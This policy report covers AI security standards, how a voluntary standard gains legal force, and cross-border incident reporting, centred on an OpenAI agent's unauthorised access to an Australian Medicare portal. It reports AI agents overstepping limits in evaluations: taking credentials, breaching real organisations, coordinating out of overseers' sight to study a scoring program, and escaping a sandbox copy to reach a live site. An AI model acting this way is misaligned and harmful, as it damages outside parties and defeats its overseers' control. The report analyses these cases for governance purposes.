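Other provisions are harder to assess. Provision 5.2.2-4 requires developers and operators to implement and publish a "clear and accessible" policy for reporting vulnerabilities. An assessor can read the policy and submit a test report to see whether anyone answers. But the provision sets no deadline for a reply or a fix, and assessors may disagree about whether a policy is clear.

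ETSI has planned a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to assess a system against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. Until assessors share a method, a certificate mostly reflects one assessor's judgment.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A contract is the simplest way to make a standard binding. EN 304 223 encourages this by recommending that organisations make sure their outside providers follow it too. If a hospital writes the standard into a purchase contract, the supplier has a legal duty to the hospital to follow it, even though no law mentions the standard. A government can do the same for everything it buys.

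EU law offers a stronger route through harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a particular law. It gains its legal effect in stages:

1. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard that covers certain legal requirements.
2. A technical committee writes the draft, and national bodies comment on it.
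3. Assessors check whether the draft matches the law. At CEN this normally happens before the final vote, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*.
4. National bodies approve the standard, and its publisher releases it.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the *Official Journal of the European Union*.

From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. A company may choose another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough.

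The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to withstand attacks like data poisoning, but it does not prescribe the technical measures. Without a harmonised standard, each company has to decide for itself how to show that it complies, and each assessor has to judge the evidence from scratch. For some biometric systems, a company that fully applies a harmonised standard can do the assessment itself, but if no such standard exists, the act requires an outside assessment.

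Following EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with EU law. ETSI developed it through its ordinary procedure, which starts with a proposal from members rather than a request from the Commission. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. ETSI labels EN 304 223 a "European Standard", but it labels drafts that support the Cyber Resilience Act, such as ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), "Harmonised European Standard".

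ETSI's table comparing the standard's requirements with those of the EU AI Act can help a company organise its evidence, but it does not oblige a regulator to accept that evidence. ETSI's publicity makes this easy to miss, because *A world first* (2026) presents the standard's new status as bringing "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act".

Britain, whose officials wrote most of the text, would also lose influence if the Commission asked ETSI for a harmonised successor. Only national bodies from EU member states give final approval to standards that the EU requests, so Britain would have no vote.

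### The delayed European standards

The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC the main task of writing standards for the AI Act, originally due by the end of April 2025, but they missed that date. Their draft on cybersecurity, EN 18282, is a separate text. The British standards body, BSI, opened it for comment in May 2026, according to its *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft may then be revised before it goes to a final vote, and the Commission will decide whether to cite it.

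Companies have had to prepare without finished harmonised standards. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote a guide to conformity assessment for the interim. AESIA describes the guide as non-binding, so a company that follows it still has to justify its compliance to a regulator.

The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the standards were late. The delay gives companies more time but makes people who depend on high-risk systems wait longer for the protection.

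To work faster, CEN has set the final vote at four weeks and lets translators work while the vote is open. From early 2027, drafters will be able to start before members have finished approving a project, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*. These measures reduce waiting but do little to resolve experts' disagreements about the content.

#### The code for general-purpose models

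Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties under the AI Act. These duties began in August 2025, when no harmonised standard was available. The Commission had therefore asked independent experts to write a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

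A company can rely on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act until a harmonised standard replaces it. A company that rejects the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, which the act reserves for harmonised standards. Even so, the code has a more definite role in EU law than EN 304 223, although no standards organisation voted on the code. The act allowed the Commission to start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, which gives them a practical reason to take the code seriously.

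### Quicker documents from the US and the Five Eyes

Government agencies can publish guidance without a vote by national standards bodies. In December 2025, the month ETSI adopted EN 304 223, NIST released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile is broader than the European standard and covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Organisations can choose the parts that fit their risks, and NIST does not certify them for using it. ETSI has compared its requirements with the profile and with Singapore's AI security guidelines so that companies can reuse some of their paperwork.

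On 1 May 2026 Five Eyes cyber agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents, a subject that EN 304 223 hardly addresses. The standard does limit an AI system's permissions on other systems, a sensible precaution for an agent with access to email or a bank account. But it names indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, not in any of its 72 provisions. In this attack, a web page or file contains hidden instructions for the model. Both agents in the International Network's joint test sometimes followed such instructions.

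The agencies only had to agree among themselves, and they can revise their advice as AI agents change. But a company cannot be certified for following this advice, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether a supplier has followed it. Guidance is therefore most useful while a technology is changing quickly, and a standard becomes more useful once people know what they want to check.

The guidance may also become the basis for a standard. The NCSC's November 2023 guidelines took about two years to become EN 304 223, by way of a British code. At the same pace, a European standard based on the May 2026 guidance would arrive around mid-2028. By then, companies may have built agents into systems that are expensive to redesign.

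ETSI has tried to avoid this problem by supplementing the general standard with narrower documents. ETSI (2026) announced a report on generative AI that will cover deepfakes and confidentiality, among other subjects. In June it released requirements for the computing platforms that train and run models, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026). A committee can publish such specifications and reports without a European vote, but each one gives small companies another text to find, read and reconcile with the others.

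### Securing a model and measuring what it can do

EN 304 223 covers attacks on AI systems, while UK AISI uses cyber ranges to measure the attacks an AI system can carry out. A developer could meet every requirement in the standard, with well-protected weights and a complete audit trail, and still sell a model that can take over a company's network. A simple customer-service model might be unable to hack anything but reveal its users' data in response to a cleverly worded request.

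The two subjects overlap when a developer decides how well to protect its model's weights. If the weights could be confidential, the standard requires "proportionate protections". The right level of protection depends partly on what a thief could do with the model, and the standard contains no test for that. A developer of a frontier model would have to rely on its own evaluations or on those of an institute such as UK AISI or CAISI.

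EN 304 223 requires security tests to find weaknesses in the system. It does not cover how to measure dangerous capabilities, and it sets no threshold for skill in hacking, biology or anything else. The International Network's principles and NIST's draft on automated tests do address how to measure such capabilities, but they are guidance, not technical standards. The EU code of practice is not a technical standard either, though it calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that include cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

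A formal standard for such measurements would have to allow for tests that go out of date quickly. UK AISI's 32-step range largely did so between April and July 2026. EN 304 223 took ten months to go from the British code to adoption, even with a nearly finished text, so a standard that named a particular range could be obsolete before it came to a vote.

A committee could instead standardise the testing procedure, for example by turning the International Network's advice on recording and reporting tests into requirements. These would still apply when the tasks changed, but they would not define which scores are dangerous.

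### Why one certificate is not enough

When it launched the code, the British government already wanted other countries to adopt similar security requirements for AI (DSIT, 2025). Shared requirements let a company build one version of a product for several countries, but they don't spare it from repeated testing.

A Canadian company that sells medical software in Leeds and Lyon could have a Canadian laboratory check it against EN 304 223 and find no faults. A hospital in Leeds might accept the laboratory's report, since the British code is voluntary and the hospital can set its own terms. In Lyon, if the software is a high-risk system under the AI Act, the company must also meet the act's requirements, and the report creates no presumption that it does.

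Mutual recognition would solve the testing part of this problem. Under the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, approved bodies in Canada can assess certain products, such as toys and machinery, against European rules, and European bodies can do the same for Canadian rules. The laws remain different, but a manufacturer can use a laboratory in its own country. The original list of products did not include AI systems. The AI Act allows bodies outside the EU to assess AI systems, but only if the EU has an agreement with their country.

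In their October 2026 agreement, the UK and Canada aim for "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", according to the Cabinet Office. Standards are interoperable if evidence for one also counts towards the other, even if their requirements differ. The two countries mention recognising security practices but not certificates or laboratories, so neither has yet promised to accept the other's tests. They also intend to identify priorities for common international standards, which suggests that they have not chosen what those standards will cover.

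Software updates would complicate any such agreement. A toy that passes a test in Canada doesn't change before it reaches France, but a developer can change a model after the test. ETSI (2026) argued that one-off audits are no longer enough for such systems, and published a method for checking them continuously and automatically. If Britain accepted a Canadian certificate, the two countries would also have to agree on who checks each new version.

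The two governments could begin with requirements on which assessors are unlikely to disagree. For example, laboratories in Ottawa and London should get the same hash from the same file. The laboratories could then assess the same few systems against vaguer provisions, such as the one on a "clear and accessible" reporting policy, and compare their verdicts before either country agreed to rely on the other's.

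## The Medicare portal incident and reporting across borders

Countries that depend on American models also need to be told when a test of one goes wrong. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on 10 September, though it had no legal duty to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

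### How the news reached Canberra

The website belongs to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. The site gives researchers aggregate statistics about Medicare. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

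In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds some dates from the Guardian.

| Australian eastern time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then enters the Medicare portal |
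| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of the incident |
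| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

By most accounts, 84 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to record the incident, and at least 29 more to write to anyone in Australia. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

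OpenAI found the activity while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

OpenAI made things worse by sending its report to a tip-off inbox that staff read once a day, which was a poor place to start the response to an intrusion. It described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and reported it the way an outside researcher reports a flaw. Coordinated disclosure works well for a flaw that nobody has used, but after an intrusion the victim also has to preserve its logs, find out what the intruder took and warn others who may be affected.

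At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response was "not good enough". He promised immediate notification and regular updates in future, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find other incidents.

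#### What changed between the first account and the second

In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, it acknowledged in its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. According to details IT-Online reproduces from the company's statement, the model retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. It also wrote files to the server. In both accounts, the model did not open individual patients' records.

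The government's first account also needed correcting. Marles had called visits by OpenAI's models to three other Australian sites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said its models had obtained configuration details and operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and reporting settings and aggregate survey results from the Victorian health department's system. It could not say whether the Victorian material should have been accessible. The models apparently downloaded only public material from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but they had tried and failed to get past access controls there.

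These corrections support Kwon's view that partial information is better than silence. They also show why one early report is not enough, since an agency that had relied on the email might have left stolen credentials unchanged.

### Hugging Face noticed for itself

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

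Hugging Face told the public about the attack on it within five days of its start, whereas Services Australia did not know about the Medicare incident until OpenAI wrote to it. One likely reason for the difference is that several hundred agents leave more traces than one agent on an old statistics portal. Hugging Face's disclosure led to the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare incident.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but California officials said it fell below their state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

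On 26 August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which added details that the victim could not have seen from its own logs. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

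These findings affect what needs fixing, because better security at Hugging Face would not stop agents from coordinating inside OpenAI's systems, and restricting access to the answers would not stop them from focusing on the scoring program. GovAI says that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions open. The public knows even less about the Medicare case, because the Australian government has not released its review's findings.

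### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI was not the only company to have such an incident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the company and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other, so the test machines had a live internet connection while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Malicious code that one model published ran on 15 outside systems.

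Another of Anthropic's models was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached an outside system in May.

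Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. In the TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts about 30 incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. The executive's own tally, based on laboratory reports and other documented cases, is above 80. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, another security company, Manifold, lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Both companies sell protection against such agents, and their lists cover different periods and kinds of incident.

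Telling an agent where it may go is evidently not enough to keep it there. In October an evaluation company, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real site twice. Epoch then proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

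If evaluators needed written consent from the owner of every system in a test, a company and its partner would have to agree on a list of targets, which might have exposed Anthropic's misunderstanding. That requirement would have done little to protect the Medicare portal, because nobody had planned to test it. Preventing that kind of incident requires controls on the network itself. OpenAI now blocks live internet access in the research environments concerned and gives its models stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the June activity and alerted staff to review it.

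Stored pages are adequate for looking up health statistics, but they work poorly for testing how an agent handles changing websites. Shared rules could require isolation by default, with evaluators having to justify any live connection and name someone who can shut the test down. National institutes would need to follow these rules too, since UK AISI's agents have also acted against real people and organisations.

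In mid-October NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. These are a natural starting point for allies, but they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and Services Australia was doing neither. The TechRadar article also criticises the definition of an incident for leaving out actions caused by hidden malicious instructions or a backdoored model. The owner of a damaged system would need the same help whatever the cause.

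### Australia's response

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review that his government had commissioned in September. He also promised a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies. The planned rules would require companies to report incidents to the government quickly, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Australian AI Safety Institute would do the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

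Australia has not yet made reporting mandatory, although some headlines said it had. The third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Albanese went further, promising that a 2027 bill would include mandatory protections. National AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are also supposed to set out how companies should notify the government, but the length of the reporting period is undecided.

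OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the incident. It has promised to set up a task force, including independent Australian experts, to recommend better ways to notify and coordinate with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. It also offered Australian bodies technical help and credits for its Daybreak tools. The credits may improve their defences, but they don't commit OpenAI to a deadline for reporting the next incident.

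### Who would have had to report

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that in most cases companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report. Neely argues that voluntary reports can work better than this suggests. Trajectory and Epoch each knew that the other would publish, and both wrote candid accounts though neither had a legal duty to. He compares such reports to the ship inspections that insurers paid for before governments regulated shipping.

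The wider record in Manifold's list is less encouraging, with companies taking a median of 70 days to disclose an incident after an agent's first action. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. A small agency that does not know it is a victim also cannot put pressure on a company by threatening to publish first.

The table compares the duties that would apply to an AI developer in four jurisdictions. It covers the EU's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act. The due dates count from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have discovered the incident.

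| | Australia | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | **Not yet**; bill planned for 2027 | Yes, since August 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 | **Not yet**; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | AI companies, with the exact scope undecided | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
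| Trigger | Proposed: misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents involving agents | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | A critical safety incident, mainly one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California |
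| Deadline | Undecided | "Without undue delay"; the code gives 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | The Australian government | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
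| Medicare report due, if the incident qualified | No date | 17 August | 27 August | 15 August |
| Does the incident qualify? | Probably, under the proposed trigger | Doubtful | Almost certainly not | Probably not, even if the law had been in force |

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives New York's starting date. Measured against these dates, OpenAI's email would have been 24 days late in the EU, 14 in California and 26 in New York. But the conditions that trigger a report matter more than the deadlines. If the Hugging Face attack did not meet California's threshold, an intrusion by one agent that harmed nobody would not meet it either. The agent got around an Australian agency's controls, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI.

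Whether EU rules required a report is harder to judge. The code's five-day category includes cyberattacks, and the Medicare intrusion could count as one. However, the harm may have been too slight for a "serious incident", and it happened outside the EU. The act also mainly governs models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. OpenAI did tell EU authorities about Hugging Face, but this does not show that it had to report, because a company may report an incident when it is unsure whether the rules require it.

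Even a timely report under any of the three foreign laws would not have gone to Australia. Californian officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the act does not mention foreign governments. The EU and New York rules likewise require the developer to report to its regulator, but not to tell a victim abroad. A cross-border duty would need to require developers to report also to the national cyber agency of the country where the affected system is.

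Under all three foreign rules, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so none would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found out. New York's wording also gives a developer some room to keep investigating before it "determines" that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay. Australia could reduce both problems by requiring companies to monitor agents during tests and to send a first report as soon as they reasonably suspect an incident.

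A reporting threshold can also be too low. If companies had to report every time an agent clicked a link it shouldn't have, officials would struggle to find the serious cases. Intrusion into someone else's system would be a clearer trigger than "misaligned behaviour" or a minimum number of injuries, because a company can recognise an intrusion before anyone knows how much harm it did.

In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned an official to design a process for reporting them to the federal government. That process too would send reports to Washington first. The incident-reporting promises of November 2026 are separate from all these laws.

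### What stops companies and governments from sharing

A company that reports an incident like this admits that its software entered someone else's computer without permission. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a company is safer giving less formal notice.

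Two of the review's recommendations are in tension. One proposes protections for developers who report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules. Under those rules, a regulator generally cannot use what a company tells the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyber incident as evidence against it. The other suggests an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The two are compatible if protection depends on prompt reporting and does not cover recklessness. If the offence were introduced before the protections, companies would have a reason to keep fewer records.

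Under competition law, rivals such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can exchange technical warnings about an attack with fairly little legal risk. Agreeing to delay their releases until they have all fixed a problem would be much riskier, even if safety were their only motive.

Privacy was a small obstacle to reporting the Medicare case, since OpenAI found only aggregate statistics and technical material. If the agent had opened patients' files, OpenAI's logs might have contained copies of them, and sending the complete logs to another company or country could have exposed the patients again. An early report can avoid this by describing the kind of data involved without including it.

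Governments also withhold information. Albanese suggested that the full review was being kept secret for national security reasons. The review may well describe weaknesses that agencies have not yet fixed, but other countries with similar portals cannot learn from it while it stays secret. Allies have a similar problem with confidential test results.

#### The American law on threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US law that protects companies when they share threat data. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an intrusion or a method of defeating a security control. If a company follows the act's rules, it is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, and the sharing is exempt from antitrust law. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.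 Information it gives the federal government is also exempt from public-records requests.

The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and later extensions kept it in force only until 30 September 2026. Information shared before that date stays protected, but protection for anything companies share afterwards depends on Congress renewing the act again. Short extensions make it hard for a company to build a permanent reporting system around the law.

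Renewing the act would not solve the cross-border problem. The act authorises companies to share with the US government and with "non-Federal entities", a term it defines to exclude foreign governments. It would therefore not have protected OpenAI for its email to Services Australia. The act also covers only part of an AI incident. The agent's route into a system may count as a threat indicator, but an explanation of how training led the agent to look for that route probably does not. Other developers need that explanation to avoid the same mistake.

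### Channels that already exist

Several existing channels could have carried parts of this information sooner. CISA's coordinated disclosure programme can help when many organisations use the same faulty software. The agency also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes threat data between participants' computers, and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which companies and agencies plan responses to attacks. These channels are useful for warning defenders about a technique, but they are not meant for investigating why a company's own model used it.

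In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Through the Forum, a company that discovers an internet connection in a supposedly offline test can warn competitors that may use the same evaluation partner. Most of the leading American developers are members, so a warning can reach them quickly. But the agreement is between companies and gives an affected government no right to be told.

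The simplest way for OpenAI to report an urgent intrusion in Australia was to call the Australian Signals Directorate, which runs a 24-hour cyber security hotline. OpenAI could also have told CISA, which works with the directorate regularly through the Five Eyes partnership. Either call would have reached people whose job is to handle intrusions, while the email to Services Australia took five days to reach such people. Developers and national cyber agencies could agree on named contacts now, without waiting for Australia's bill or for Congress.

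## The Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies promised to evaluate models by common methods, to be able to shut them down and to warn each other of incidents. Six days later ten governments, led by the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the supply chains and infrastructure behind AI from hostile actors. The United States did not join the Paris Call. Neither declaration is legally binding.

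### Who signed in Paris

President Macron hosted the meeting, and about 50 people took part in person or by video. It continued a discussion that G7 leaders had held with the heads of AI companies in Evian on 17 June. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, give different lists of signatories.

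| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

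The Dutch list is later but may contain mistakes. Its eight foreign governments are the eight that Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists as attending, so someone may have confused attendance with signature. Alternatively, Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK may have signed overnight, since the Canadian page described the declaration as open to new endorsements. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an early signatory. But on the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six governments and ten companies. Only the six governments on both lists are certain to have signed.

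The published texts differ too. In the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree that they urgently need results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian copy leaves out "and verification".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. The United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, also sent representatives but did not sign. China, Google and Meta had not signed either, according to BetaKit, and neither official list includes Amazon or xAI. Google's absence makes it harder to compare new models, because the company has not promised to report its results in the common format.

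### What the signatories promised

The French presidency called the Paris Call the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Companies had already made similar promises in the Frontier Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which the signatories cite. The Paris Call also gives tasks to governments.

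None of the clauses has a deadline, and the signatories did not appoint anyone to check compliance. The last column of the table therefore describes what an outsider could do to check.

| Promise | Who has to act | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers and developers together | See whether they publish one and which signatories use it |
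| Common technical standards | The same groups, through a standards organisation they have not named | Look for a project at ISO, ETSI or a similar body |
| Findings published in one format | Every signatory that evaluates models | Compare each model launch with what the developer and testers publish |
| A shared public repository | All signatories, with no host or budget named | Count who has contributed, and for which models |
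| Independent evaluation | Developers | Ask evaluators which version they received, when, and with what safeguards |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Watch a drill and time how long the last process takes to stop |
| Warnings about incidents | Governments, researchers and developers | Compare the date of each discovery with the date of the warning |

#### A common way to evaluate models

The framework is meant to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. Three groups share the task and none leads it, so each can wait for the others. The signatories recognise the role that the International Network "can play" in making results comparable, but do not put it in charge.

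The promise to publish is firmer, because the signatories "agree to publish" their non-sensitive findings and anyone can check whether they do. They still have to design the format, and in February the International Network's members could not agree on how flexible a common template for test reports should be. The Network's later guidance on what evaluators should record would be a starting point.

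Each publisher also decides which of its findings are sensitive. Suppose a developer runs 20 cyber tests and publishes only the 12 in which its model performed poorly. Readers of the repository would think the model was harmless. The developer could avoid this by listing all 20 tests and marking the results it withheld, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

The repository could hold benchmarks, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Global News expects a standard format to improve on the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models. Some of the protocols would also help attackers, so the signatories will probably have to keep part of the collection private or leave it out.

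#### Outside testing and shutdown

Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already lets UK AISI or CAISI test its models does not have to change anything. The clause also does not specify when testing should happen, so it probably would not have prevented the interruption in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 before UK AISI could test it.

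All the signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This is the strongest wording in the declaration, but it has no effect in countries that have no such standards.

The shutdown promise is clearer. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop any model within their control, including during training and internal use, though restricting or pausing a model counts as well as shutting it down completely. Covering internal use is an advance, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal during the company's own training and evaluation. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Call.

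However, a shutdown mechanism is useful only if somebody notices that it is needed. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in each intrusion only after the intrusion was over. Developers merely "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring, and they refer to monitoring a model's emerging capabilities, not what its agents are doing on a network.

A developer also cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, which edits the model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They say it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models for research, but do not promise any particular countermeasure.

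#### Warnings, whistleblowers and liability

All three groups commit to early-warning systems. They want to classify incidents in the same way and share "timely" information about serious cyber incidents, loss of control and early signs of serious harm. This covers more than California's reporting threshold does, and could include an intrusion like the one in Australia, which did not sign. But the signatories do not define "timely", and they plan only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also give victims no right to a warning.

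Governments also commit to offer secure channels through which whistleblowers, including AI companies' employees, can report systemic risks without retaliation. A government can open such a channel without waiting for any other signatory, so this promise should be one of the first that voters and journalists can check. Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

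### Whether a voluntary text is worth having

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, such as a level of hacking skill above which developers agree not to release a model to the public. CeSIA has campaigned for limits of this kind since at least autumn 2025, when its director promoted the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Pillay, 2025), that initiative seeks an international agreement to ban or strictly limit the most dangerous AI behaviour and uses.

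Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, did not object to the promises themselves, but he told Global News that they would never work without regulators to follow up on them, because the industry's voluntary standards had not worked before.

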